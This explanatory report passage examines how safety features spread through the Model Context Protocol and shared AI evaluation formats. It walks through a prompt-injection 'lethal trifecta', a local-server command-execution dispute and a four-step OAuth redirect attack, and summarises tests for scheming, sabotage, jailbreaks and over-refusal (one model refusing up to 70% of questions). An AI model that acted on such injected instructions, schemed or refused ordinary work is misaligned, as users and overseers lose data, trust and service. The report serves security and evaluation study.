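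A label on one tool also can't describe what several tools can do together. The blog post gives the example of a combination that software developer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. An email search tool may be safe by itself, but if the same agent can also read web pages and send messages, instructions on a web page could get it to find private emails and send them to an attacker. Users often combine tools from several servers, so the developer of any one server may not know that all three capabilities are present.

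At the time of the post, contributors had made five proposals for new annotations or related features. GitHub and OpenAI staff jointly wrote one of them, on trust and sensitive data, after running into gaps when they used MCP in their own products. This is some evidence that companies that adopt a shared standard can contribute safety ideas to it. But the July 2026 changelog doesn't list any new behavioural annotation. According to the post, developers who need a guarantee should use network controls or a sandbox, which limits what a program can reach, rather than an annotation.

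### The dispute over local servers

In April 2026, the security company OX Security criticized how MCP starts local servers. A configuration setting tells the client which command to run. According to OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers*, Anthropic's official software development kits (SDKs), the ready-made code that many developers build on, would run whatever command they received. In products that let outsiders influence the setting, an attacker could run their own commands.

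OX Security reported that it had run commands on six live platforms, and that nine of eleven MCP directories had accepted a harmless test version of a malicious server. Its disclosures led to at least ten vulnerability reports rated high or critical. The figure of 200,000 servers needs more caution because it is an upper estimate of how many could be vulnerable, not a count of servers attacked. OX Security sells tools that detect the problem, which gives it a reason to present its findings dramatically, though that doesn't make them wrong.

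OX Security asked Anthropic to change the SDKs so that they would start only servers described in an approved manifest, or run only commands on an approved list. SecurityWeek's *‘By Design’ Flaw in MCP Could Enable Widespread AI Supply Chain Attacks* reports further proposals, including a sandbox and a "dangerous mode" that developers would have to switch on. OX Security mainly argued that one change in the shared code would protect everyone who built on it, whereas leaving the checks to thousands of developers guaranteed that some would get them wrong.

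Anthropic declined to change the design. According to OX Security, Anthropic called the behaviour a secure default and considered checking inputs the developer's job. VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* notes that "expected" was the only word Anthropic had stated on the record, and the rest was OX Security's description. VentureBeat gives the best technical argument for Anthropic's position, that filtering the commands would either break local connections or move the problem elsewhere. A local server is a program that the client has to run. An attacker who can't put a harmful command in the setting could put harmful code in the server itself.

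Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different situations. If a user installs a malicious server, a list of approved commands won't help much, because the server can do its damage after an ordinary start. But if a website lets a stranger's input reach the setting, visitors can start programs, which the site's owner never intended. A strict default in the SDK could stop many such attacks, even if the developer had forgotten about them. It wouldn't stop all of them. One of the vulnerabilities OX Security reported was a way around another product's list of approved commands.

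Other companies gave similar answers. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post critical of Anthropic, quotes the developers of FastMCP, a toolkit for building MCP software, as saying that it starts a program "by design, per the MCP specification". LangChain, which makes a framework for AI applications, said the application's author was responsible. The developers of Cursor, a coding tool, pointed out that users have to accept a change to the setting. Google called the problem a known issue with no fix planned soon. A standard can thus spread safety features and also a view about who is responsible for safety. Adopters could still do better on their own. SecurityWeek reports that GitHub's version withstood OX Security's tests because it had checks on installation.

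Later changes were mostly to guidance. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic updated its security advice to recommend using these local connections "with caution". Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* treats the trust between a client and a local server as intentional, and warns that the STDIO connection is "not a sandbox". The July 2026 changelog lists no change to how clients start local servers.

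The Model Context Protocol has a consent rule that predates the dispute. Auth0 (2026), a company that sells sign-in software, describes it as part of the November 2025 update. Under the protocol's *Security Best Practices*, a client that offers one-click installation of a local server MUST show the user the full command, warn that it could be dangerous and wait for approval. Running the server in a sandbox is only recommended (SHOULD). The consent rule helps people installing a server on their own computer, but it would do little to protect the owner of a website with the flaw that OX Security described, because the person who sees the warning might be the attacker.

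### The cost of adding security after adoption

Over five versions, the maintainers made most of the login's internal checks mandatory but kept the login itself optional. They kept human confirmation and sandboxing as recommendations. The table shows each feature's latest requirement level and whether the other side of the connection could notice if a company skipped it.

| Safety feature | Requirement level | Could the other side notice its absence? |
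|---|---|---|
| Login for a remote server | OPTIONAL | Yes, but the client may connect anyway |
| PKCE during login | MUST | Yes |
| Rejecting tokens meant for other servers | MUST | Yes, by sending the wrong kind of token as a test |
| Human able to refuse a tool call | SHOULD | No |
| Distrusting annotations from untrusted servers | MUST | No |
| Consent before one-click local installation | MUST, in the security guidance | No |
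| Sandbox for local servers | SHOULD | Not reliably |

The maintainers wrote MUST for some features that no other company can see, but a company that ignores those rules will probably still connect to everyone else. PKCE has both the strong wording and a practical penalty for leaving it out, so it is the best candidate in MCP for a safety feature that spreads with the protocol.

Adding these features late made more work for developers. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft had all announced their support before the June 2025 rules on tokens existed, and developers who built to the March version had to change their login code. For example, the March and June 2025 versions recommended dynamic registration (SHOULD), and the November version made it optional (MAY). It has been deprecated since July 2026, meaning that the maintainers plan to remove it. A team that followed the original advice within weeks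 would have needed a second registration method before the end of 2025.

Compatibility with older products also weakens new safeguards. For example, a client skips the check of the identifier in the July 2026 login response if the authorization server neither advertises nor sends the identifier, because refusing the login would cut off every older server. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) says a future version is expected to require the identifier. Until then, users whose sign-in systems haven't added it aren't protected by the check. The maintainers also promised in July to keep deprecated features for at least twelve months, which gives companies time to adapt but also keeps methods the maintainers no longer recommend in the specification.

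The late start also had some benefits. The maintainers could borrow from existing OAuth standards and see which problems arose in use. Descope, another company that sells sign-in software, describes the July 2026 login changes as mostly additions that formalise what mature systems were already doing, so upgrading those systems presumably took little work. Under the earlier model, requiring a full login from the start might also have put off early adopters.

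Shared code makes it easier to adopt new versions of the protocol. According to the Model Context Protocol's November 2025 changelog, the maintainers began sorting SDKs into tiers with requirements for supporting new features. Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, reports that all four SDKs in the top tier supported the July 2026 version by the end of its first day. That is fast for a protocol whose SDKs had passed 400 million downloads a month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026).

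But an SDK can't make every safety decision. Kale, who builds agent systems, argues that the July version moved enforcement from the protocol to companies' own developers. The removal of sessions, which had let a server treat a series of messages as one conversation, supports this. A shopping server now gives the client an identifier for the user's basket, and the client returns it with each request. If the server doesn't check whose basket it is, anyone who obtains the identifier can change the order. Earlier versions had a similar risk with session identifiers, so the duty to check isn't entirely new. The security guidance forbids servers from treating possession of the identifier as proof of identity, but the shopping server's developer still has to write the check.

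## What deployed systems do, and who enforces the rules

Researchers can measure some of these checks from outside. Two studies from 2026 examined logins on remote MCP servers, and a third examined whether AI applications ask the user before running a tool. The two login studies appear to contradict each other because they counted different servers.

### Logins on live servers

*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looked for servers using FOFA and Shodan, two search engines that index services connected to the internet. Searches for text typical of MCP returned 28,715 addresses. The researchers sent each one the message that opens an MCP connection and kept the 7,973 that gave a valid reply. They checked 100 of these by hand, and 99 were real MCP servers.

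| Type of login | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| Static token or key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

A static token or key is a fixed string that works much like a password. On the servers with no login, anyone who found the address could use the tools. The specification allows this. The researchers examined a random selection of these servers, and most were tests or demonstrations without sensitive data. But one was a company's customer database, intended for internal use, where any visitor could look up more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and physical addresses. The share of servers that put someone's data at risk is therefore probably well below 40.55%, though the exact figure is unknown.

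Zhou and colleagues then tested how well the OAuth logins worked. They examined 119 servers in depth and found at least one flaw in each, with 325 flaws in total. (Their counts for the individual types of flaw add up to 335, so the total is approximate.) The 119 are what remained after several rounds of selection:

| Stage | Servers |
|---|---|
| Had an OAuth login | 2,428 |
| Advertised dynamic registration | 1,118 |
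| Duplicates | −387 |
| Needed no login after all | −32 |
| Couldn't be tested | −573 |
| Completed the login without any action by the user | −7 |
| Tested in depth | 119 |

The researchers tested only servers with dynamic registration, which lets applications sign themselves up, because registering by hand with each of the others would have taken too long. This skews the result, because dynamic registration is also where they found the most flaws. They found at least one such flaw on 115 of the 119 servers, and a server without dynamic registration can't have that kind of flaw. The 573 untestable servers include 316 behind strict company access controls, which may well be safer than average. The final sample isn't random and covers about 5% of the OAuth servers and 1.5% of all live servers, so its 100% flaw rate can't be applied to the rest.

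The rate is also less unusual than it seems. Zhou and colleagues cite an earlier test of 100 ordinary OAuth providers in which 97 left at least one threat unaddressed.

### Flaws that honest software doesn't notice

The most common flaw, on 114 of the 119 servers, was that an anonymous applicant could register any return address. An attacker can exploit this as follows:

1. The attacker registers an application and gives a return address on the attacker's own website.
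2. The attacker sends the victim a link to the genuine login page, with the new application's identifier in it.
3. The victim signs in and approves the access.
4. The server sends the temporary code to the attacker's website, and the attacker exchanges it for a token.

PKCE, the one-time proof that protects a stolen code, doesn't help here. The attacker started the login and therefore knows the secret.

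The developers aren't solely to blame for this, because the specification recommended dynamic registration for most of 2025. Still, a server can restrict the return addresses it accepts, and seven of the nine entries that the researchers obtained in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities concern a failure to do so.

The results for PKCE are more surprising, because MCP requires every client to use it. Of the 119 servers, 81 (68%) accepted logins without PKCE or with a weak version that sends the secret itself instead of its hash. A client that follows the rules always sends the strong version, so its logins succeed and nobody notices that the server doesn't require it. The gap matters only when an attacker sends a request without PKCE. One server in the study also failed to check return addresses, so an attacker could redirect a victim's code and use it without any secret. In the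 earlier test of ordinary OAuth providers, the same attack worked against 43% of those that supported PKCE.

PKCE seemed to be MCP's best candidate for a safety feature that spreads with the protocol, because each side can detect when it is missing. These results suggest that, for such a feature to spread, the side that can detect an omission must also refuse the connection. A server's developer has no compatibility reason to add that refusal, since every honest client can connect without it.

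The specification's weak wording may also have contributed. It says only that authorization servers SHOULD display extra warnings when the return address is on the user's own computer. On 72 of the servers, the consent page didn't show where the code would go. Zhou and colleagues think many developers implemented "only the minimum flow needed for interoperability" and left the security checks incomplete, roughly as the economics of compatibility would predict.

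### The hosting platform's default

Sohail (2026), in *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, found that most servers had a login. The sample came from two public registries instead of the open internet. It included all 29 remote servers in MCP's official registry and 150 servers, from three levels of popularity, listed by Smithery, a company that also hosts MCP servers. Sohail could reach only 76 of the 179, so many of the listings were probably out of date.

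| Result | On Smithery's platform | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Demanded a login | 53 | 10 |
| Open to anyone | 0 | 7 |
| Connection failed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 56 | 20 |

Of these servers, 83% required a login and 9% were open, while Zhou and colleagues found 59% with some form of login and 41% open. The main reason for the difference is that a single platform supplied 56 of Sohail's 76 servers. Of the 17 servers outside that platform with a clear result, 7 were open, which is also 41%. With so few servers, a match that close is partly luck, but it suggests that the two studies' findings differ less than their totals imply.

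The searches also reached different parts of the internet. An internet-wide search picks up forgotten tests that nobody would put in a registry. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss servers behind a content delivery network, which passes visitors' traffic through its own machines. One such network, Cloudflare's, carried 85.5% of the servers Sohail reached. Sohail also dates the measurements to June 2025, when MCP's login rules were new. Sohail recorded only whether a server required a login and did not try to get around it, so the logins on Smithery could have the same flaws as the 119.

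Smithery puts a shared gateway in front of the servers it hosts, and the gateway handles the OAuth login so that developers don't have to write one. This is a plausible reason why 53 of 56 servers on Smithery had a login, compared with 10 of 20 elsewhere, but the data show only a correlation. Developers who choose Smithery might care more about security or handle more private data, and might have added a login anyway. If they would have done so at the 50% rate found elsewhere, 28 of the 56 servers would have had a login without the platform's default, and the default would account for the other 25. If all 53 developers would have added one, the default accounts for none. A stronger study would follow the same servers before and after they moved to the platform.

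The logins also made it harder to check the servers for safety. Sohail used an automated scanner that reads a server's tool descriptions and looks for hidden instructions to the AI model. It could examine only the seven open servers, and it rated all of them safe. Another 63 of the 76 servers responded but required a login, which blocked the scanner. Sohail had also planned to train a program to predict from public information which servers were dangerous, but the scan had found no dangerous servers for the program to learn from.

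A login that keeps strangers away from a user's files also keeps independent researchers from checking whether the server is malicious. Sohail suggests a public, signed log of tool descriptions that outsiders could inspect without logging in, an idea taken from Certificate Transparency, the public record of the certificates that identify websites. Until something like it exists, the organisations best placed to inspect these servers are those that can require operators to give them access.

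### Approval steps in AI applications

An application's source code can show whether it asks for confirmation, which scanning servers can't reveal. For *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications*, Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi (2026) collected the source code of 1,723 open-source applications that use MCP servers and had an AI model classify how each one controls its tools. The model was right 98.3% of the time on 50 applications that the researchers had labelled by hand.

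| What the application does | Share |
|---|---|
| Keeps a log of at least some MCP activity | 90.8% |
| Uses an official MCP software kit | 81.1% |
| Has a list of which servers or tools are switched on | 77.2% |
| Waits for the user's approval before a tool runs | 37.2% |

All of these applications had adopted MCP, but little more than a third had implemented the confirmation step that the specification recommends. In NextChat, for example, the model's request goes straight to the tool, and the application only logs it. ChatMCP shows a box that stays open until the user allows or cancels the call. One application in five had neither an approval step nor a list of permitted tools, so if an attacker's hidden instructions led the model to call a tool, nothing in the application would stop the tool from running.

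The study counts a small project the same as a popular one and leaves out closed products such as ChatGPT, so the 37.2% doesn't measure how many people have this protection. Nearly a third of the applications are developer tools or background infrastructure, where a pop-up may make little sense. According to a March 2026 post on the Model Context Protocol blog, people who build autonomous agents tend to regard confirmations as friction and rely on sandboxes instead, which the study didn't count. A sandbox can prevent a tool from deleting files outside a folder, but it doesn't help much if an agent with permission to send email writes to the wrong person.

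### How directories turn advice into a condition of access

OpenAI and Anthropic each run a directory where users find MCP servers that work with their products. Developers value a listing, so the two companies can set stricter requirements than the protocol does. For example, both directories require tool annotations, which are optional in MCP. Model Context Protocol says that keeping annotations optional made it easier for developers to start but left many servers without them.

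| Rule | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only label | True or false on every tool | On every read-only tool |
| Destructive label | True or false on every tool | On every tool that modifies or deletes data |
| Label for contact with outside systems | True or false on every tool | Not in the list of required labels |
| Login | If there is one, it must be transparent and request only necessary permissions | If the server needs one, it must use OAuth 2.0 |
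| Account for reviewers | Required if the server has a login | Required |

OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* define the labels more strictly than everyday usage might. A tool that sends email isn't read-only, and overwriting a file counts as destructive even if the user can undo it. Anthropic rejects any tool that combines reading and writing, because one label can't describe both. The developer has to split it, for example into one tool that finds calendar events and another that deletes them.

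These rules affect what developers do. Anthropic's older help page *What is MCP?* attributes 30% of rejections to missing annotations and calls the requirement "not optional". OpenAI appears to enforce its rule automatically through its submission form. In the OpenAI forum post *MCP submission blocked*, a developer describes being blocked because the form reported missing labels, even though the developer had already set all of them. The check can therefore also stop servers that comply.

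The specification recommends OAuth for remote servers that need a login, but Anthropic's directory policy requires it. In the survey by Zhou and colleagues, 29% of servers used static tokens or keys, and these would have to change before they could join that directory. Neither company requires a login on servers that don't need one. Anthropic's policy requires "secure" OAuth but doesn't mention PKCE or return addresses, so a server's login could satisfy the published wording and still contain the most common flaws.

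In the earlier model, a gatekeeper's influence depends on its chance of catching an omission. A program can detect a missing label almost every time, but a false label is much harder to catch because someone has to compare it with what the tool does. OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements* list mismatched labels among the common reasons for rejection, so reviewers catch some of them. OpenAI also rescans published servers periodically. If a tool's description or labels have changed, users keep the old version until the new one passes.

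But OpenAI stores only the tool's definition, while the tool itself runs on the developer's server. A dishonest developer could change what the tool does without changing the definition. Comparing the definition with the published version wouldn't reveal the change, although OpenAI also investigates user reports.

Anthropic's directory has two levels of review. An automatic scan is enough for a "Community" listing, but reviewers test every tool before granting the "Verified" label. Anthropic warns that "Verification isn't a security audit." Its reviewers get a test account, as do OpenAI's if the server has a login, so they can see the tool descriptions that Sohail's scanner couldn't reach. However, neither company promises in its directory's published rules to make the review results public.

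Users can also bypass the directories. According to OpenAI's *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT*, a user whose account allows it can add a server by entering its address and ticking a box to accept the risk. Anthropic offers custom connections on its paid plans. A developer who fails the review loses visibility in the directory but can still reach anyone willing to type in an address. The directories therefore control only part of the benefit of the network, so the gatekeeper in the earlier model would have to catch more omissions to compensate.

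### When client software asks the user

The annotations protect users only if the application acts on them. Anthropic says that in Claude, read-only tools can run without a confirmation for each call, while destructive tools always prompt the user. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Developer mode* describes a similar rule for people who test their own servers. ChatGPT treats a tool without the read-only label as one that changes things, and by default asks before running it. Both companies therefore built the specification's cautious approach into widely used software.

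According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the company's coding agent, Codex, requires approval for a tool labeled destructive even if the tool is also labeled read-only. Vaughan (2026), in *The Writes Mode*, describes a stricter setting that prompts the user again each time a tool could change something, so approving one deletion doesn't approve the next.

These protections depend on settings that people can change. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists options from "Always ask" to "Allow all actions". The most permissive option isn't available as a standard account-wide setting, though a user may be able to choose it for a single app. In Codex, users can turn the prompts off or have a second AI agent review the requests. That agent might be more alert than a person tired from answering many prompts, but a human is then no longer reviewing each request.

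Defaults matter because few people change them. GitHub offers a read-only mode for its MCP server, and about 17% of users have switched it on, according to Model Context Protocol. By contrast, developers get Smithery's login by default.

Trust in the labels is a weak point. Model Context Protocol reports that most clients trust a server once it has been installed. In ChatGPT's developer mode, a false read-only label might therefore be enough to avoid the confirmation prompt. OpenAI warns developers about malicious servers, and says that ChatGPT's ordinary confirmations also depend on the context of the action. This makes the consumer product safer than it would be if it relied on the label alone.

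Applications can also be too cautious. In *MCP Annotations Being Ignored*, developers complain that ChatGPT asked for permission to use tools they had correctly labelled as read-only. These unnecessary requests do no direct harm, but they weaken developers' incentive to label tools.

### The precedent of HTTPS

HTTPS, the encrypted version of the web's basic protocol, is probably the best example of an optional safety feature that became nearly universal. It prevents others on the network from reading or altering what a browser and a website send each other. A site needs a certificate, which lets the browser check that it has reached the right domain. For years, many sites used HTTPS only for logins and payments, partly because certificates cost money and someone had to install and renew them.

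Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit, began issuing free certificates to the public through an automated process in December 2015. Browser makers then discouraged sites from remaining unencrypted. From January 2017, Google's Chrome marked unencrypted pages as "Not secure" if they asked for passwords or card numbers, and in July 2018 it extended the warning to all unencrypted pages. Browsers also began to reserve some features, such as access to the user's location, for encrypted sites.

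Let's Encrypt has tracked the change with data from the Firefox browser. HTTPS accounted for less than 40% of page loads at the end of 2015, 58% in June 2017 and 81% in February 2020. Much of the growth came before Chrome's general warning, so the warning can't be the only cause. Hosting companies also helped. In 2016, for example, WordPress.com turned on HTTPS for all the sites it hosted, with no work required from their owners. Because these changes overlapped, it is hard to say how much each contributed. In the earlier model, free certificates reduced the cost of HTTPS, while the warnings and reserved features increased the disadvantages of leaving it out.

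MCP has some of these conditions, but they differ from one safety feature to another:

| Condition that helped HTTPS | Login on an MCP server | Tool annotations | Confirmation in the application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap and easy to add | On some hosting platforms | Yes | Fairly, but it interrupts users |
| Others can see if it is missing | Yes | Yes, but they can't see if it is false | Only by using the application or reading its code |
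| A gatekeeper penalises its absence | Only where the server needs a login | Yes, in the directories | Not in the directories |
| Regular public measurement | No, only separate studies | No | No |

MCP did inherit HTTPS itself. All seven open servers in Sohail's study used encrypted connections, although none required a login. Encryption was already standard on the web when people built these servers.

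Annotations have the most in common with HTTPS, since they take little work to add and two large companies require them. But an AI application can't verify that a tool is read-only the way a browser can mathematically check a certificate. HTTPS has a similar limit, because a fraudulent website can also get a valid certificate. The visitor's connection to that site is encrypted, but this doesn't show that the site is honest.

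Login is harder to enforce with warnings than encryption is. Almost every website can use encryption without inconveniencing visitors, so Chrome could warn about all unencrypted pages. But a public weather server doesn't need a login, and an application that warned about every server without one would mostly raise false alarms. To avoid them, the application would have to identify which servers hold private data, and MCP has no reliable label for that yet.

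No outside party enforces user confirmation in MCP the way browser makers enforced encryption on other people's websites. The companies that run the MCP directories also make the applications that are supposed to ask the user for confirmation, so they would have to police themselves.

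## Shared evaluation formats and whether their results can be compared

A difference in how two companies run a safety test doesn't break either company's product the way a mistake in a protocol would. Both companies still get a score, so the mismatch can go unnoticed for years.

AI companies can share the software that runs a test, the questions in it, or the rules for running it and reporting the result. Two scores are comparable only if both the questions and the rules match. Shared software makes this easier, but companies that use the same software can still choose different questions and rules.

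### Test software

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, released Inspect as free software in May 2024. An evaluation in Inspect has a set of tasks, a "solver" and a "scorer". The solver determines how the model works on each task, including its instructions, tools and step limit. The scorer marks the result. Because these parts are separate, a researcher doesn't have to rewrite a test to run it on another company's model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, runs benchmarks in Inspect. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates what AI agents can do, moved its tests to Inspect in early 2026.

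Inspect saves its users a lot of engineering work, which is a good reason to adopt it. But it can run a mathematics quiz as easily as a test of whether a model can help make a weapon, so, like AGENTS.md, it can spread without spreading any particular safety norm.

Petri, an auditing tool that Anthropic built on Inspect and released in October 2025, has more safety content. The user describes a scenario in a few sentences, such as an AI agent discovering fraud at the company it works for. A second AI model, the auditor, then plays the people and software that the tested model deals with over many turns. A third model, the judge, scores the conversation for behaviour such as deception or cooperation with harmful requests. Anthropic supplied 111 scenarios and tried them on 14 models from several companies.

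AISI was an early user of Petri and later built on it to test whether Claude models would sabotage safety research. This shows that the tool is useful outside Anthropic, though a government tester has different motives from a rival developer. Petri's scores depend on which models act as auditor and judge. A more persistent auditor will probably provoke more bad behaviour, so two organisations using Petri may get different results for the same model.

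### Test questions

Developers have shared test questions for much longer. When researchers published MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, in 2020, the best model scored 43.9%, compared with 25% for random guessing. According to Understanding AI, GPT-4.1 reached 90.2% in 2025, and companies then stopped reporting MMLU scores. About 6.5% of MMLU questions contain errors, so scores much above 93% are impossible without cheating.

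Tests of dangerous capabilities also become less useful as models improve, and the consequences are more serious. A low score is some evidence that a model lacks the capability. Once the best models solve every problem, the test can no longer provide that reassurance or measure how far their abilities exceed it.

A harder test is "The Last Ones", AISI's 32-step simulation of an attack on a company's network. *How good is Mythos?*, an online analysis of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, reports that AISI ran the test on that model and on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in at least one of ten attempts. Anthropic reported the result in its system card and estimated that the attack would take an expert more than ten hours.

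Because AISI tested both companies' models itself, the comparison is more trustworthy than one based on the companies' separate reports. AISI keeps the simulation private, which makes it hard for developers to train their models on it but also prevents other researchers from rerunning the test to check the result.

### One benchmark with two sets of rules

Several developers have reported results on Cybench, a public set of 40 challenges from hacking competitions. In September 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 76.5% of the challenges when given ten attempts at each. A month earlier, xAI had reported an "unguided" success rate of 43% for Grok 4, meaning that the model got no hints about the intermediate steps.

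Claude seems to be far ahead, but the two numbers may not measure the same thing. Suppose that xAI's figure is an average over single attempts. If a model solves a challenge with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts is

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰.

Grok 4's score with ten attempts would therefore depend on how its successes were distributed:

| How a model could average 43% on single attempts | Score with ten attempts |
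|---|---|
| It always solves 43% of the challenges and never solves the rest | 43% |
| It always solves 20%, solves another 46% half the time, and never solves the rest | About 66% |
| It has a 43% chance on every challenge | 99.6% |

The published averages aren't enough to determine which model was better at hacking. Different prompts and tools could also widen or narrow the gap. For example, a model that can run its own code and read the error messages has a large advantage over one that has to write a working attack without testing it.

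Ten attempts is a reasonable limit when the test represents an attacker who can keep trying unnoticed, and one is reasonable when a first failure would raise the alarm. But a developer can choose whichever rule makes its model look better, and on safety tests that may be the one that gives a lower score. A high score on an ordinary ability benchmark helps sell the model, whereas a high score on a hacking test may oblige the company to pay for more safeguards.

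### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon has a stricter set of rules, and METR applies them to models from many companies. The method works roughly like this:

1. METR collects tasks, mostly in software, and finds out how long each one takes a skilled person.
2. It runs a model on every task several times and records the successes.
3. It fits a curve for the chance of success, which falls as tasks get longer for people.
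4. The model's time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve has the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−b · log₂(h / t))),

where t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon and b is how steeply success falls with length. Take a hypothetical model with h = 4 hours and b = 0.6. It succeeds on 77% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 23% of sixteen-hour tasks. If METR required 80% success instead of 50%, the same results would give a horizon of about 48 minutes. A headline about a "four-hour" model therefore means little unless the reader knows the required success rate.

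METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's leading model in late 2025, had a 50% horizon of nearly five hours, meaning it had about a 50% chance of completing tasks that would take a person that long. The model may finish them much sooner.

The LessWrong post *anthropic is going all in on ability without intelligence* points out that METR's short tasks are often easy, such as a web search, while its long ones also require much more specialised knowledge. A rising time horizon may therefore partly reflect better knowledge of machine learning rather than a greater ability to stay on task for hours. Two models can still be compared on the same tasks, but the results are harder to apply to other kinds of work.

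The measure also requires tasks that the best models still fail. METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that capabilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure. If a model succeeds on most of the longest tasks available, its horizon has to be extrapolated, and the estimate depends more on the choice of curve than it does for weaker models.

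### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's public models. Each company relaxed some of its models' safeguards so that they wouldn't interfere with the tests. The companies published the results in August. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models* quotes Anthropic as aiming to help "establish production-ready best practices" for such tests.

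OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared them with four of its own models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. The last two are reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer.

| What OpenAI tested | Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a password secret | Perfect score for both | Perfect score for o3 |
| Obeying the system's instructions when a user contradicts them | Best overall | o3 slightly behind, others further back |
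| Resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat a model's safety training | Weaker than o3 and o4-mini | o3 and o4-mini did better |
| Avoiding false statements | Refused to answer as often as 70% of the time | o3 and o4-mini refused less and made more false statements |
| Avoiding scheming against the user or developer | Sonnet 4 among the best | o3 among the best, o4-mini weak |

Anthropic found no serious misalignment in any of the OpenAI models it tested, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). It found o3 the most robust, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse, including by giving detailed instructions for making drugs.

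OpenAI warned that its comparisons between Claude and its own models were not "apples-to-apples". In the test of conflicting instructions, for example, people had searched for conversations that made particular OpenAI models misbehave, and OpenAI then replayed those conversations to Claude. Claude did well, but nobody had spent the same effort looking for Claude's weak points. In one of the jailbreak tests, errors by the automatic grader made Claude look worse than o3. After OpenAI accounted for these errors, the two models performed about equally well.

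The results on false statements depend heavily on how a tester counts refusals. Suppose two models each face 100 questions:

| | Cautious model | Talkative model |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses | 70 | 10 |
| Answers correctly | 15 | 45 |
| Answers wrongly | 15 | 45 |
| Wrong answers as a share of all questions | 15% | 45% |
| Wrong answers as a share of questions answered | 50% | 50% |

The cautious model is three times as safe as the talkative one under one rule, and equally safe under the other. A user who wants answers would prefer the talkative model because it gives three times as many correct ones. These numbers are invented, but OpenAI described the same trade-off between Claude's refusals and its own models' errors.

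The exercise spread some ideas about what to test. OpenAI valued Anthropic's less conventional scenarios, including ones about whistleblowing, because they checked its models outside the areas it normally tests. It also concluded that more standardised test software would make future rounds easier, and that government institutes such as AISI could help with this. The companies called the exercise a pilot, but it is unclear whether they have repeated it. A second round with the same questions and rules could show whether either company had fixed the problems the other found.

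### Scores without a common threshold

Even perfectly comparable scores wouldn't make companies act alike. Many developers have a frontier safety framework, a published policy that links levels of dangerous capability to required safeguards, but each developer sets its own levels. Suppose two companies' models each complete a simulated network attack in three of ten attempts. One company's framework might require tighter security at that point, while the other's might require nothing until a model can defeat a network that people are actively defending.

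A shared test helps outsiders, who can ask a company why it considers its result acceptable. But the norm of testing before release can spread without companies agreeing on what result should stop a release.

### OpenAI's proposal for common limits

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should use perplexity to compare models and inform shared safety standards. Under this proposal, developers could agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross a limit until they were good enough at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

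Perplexity measures how badly a text surprises a language model. During pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token, which here means a word or part of a word and has nothing to do with logins. If a text has N tokens and the model gives the correct ones probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) · Σ ln pᵢ).

Suppose a text has three tokens, and a model gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The model's perplexity on this text is 4, the same as if each token had been one of four equally likely options. A model that predicted every token with certainty would have a perplexity of 1. Researchers often report the logarithm of perplexity, called log-perplexity or pretraining loss. Lower is better for both measures.

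Perplexity has some advantages over a set of exam questions. It doesn't reach a ceiling as quickly as MMLU did, and a developer can measure it before deciding whether to continue with later stages of training. METR's Ajeya Cotra called it a natural metric to track and set limits on.

OpenAI published log-perplexities for 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data and found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times as fast. The acceleration could partly be a measurement problem. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but reports that the philosopher Toby Ord raised the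 possibility and that OpenAI acknowledged that its sample was small.

Pachocki conceded that publishing the figures gave competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position. Anthropic responded twelve days later with its own curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, praised the disclosure and said that labs rarely share this kind of data, but did not accept perplexity as a sufficient basis for a limit. Anthropic had adopted the practice of publishing the measurement without the limit that was supposed to make it a safety measure.

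### Whether two companies' perplexities can be compared

Outsiders can't yet use the two loss curves to tell which company is ahead. Each company measured loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the curves can be compared, according to Faisal's *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026).

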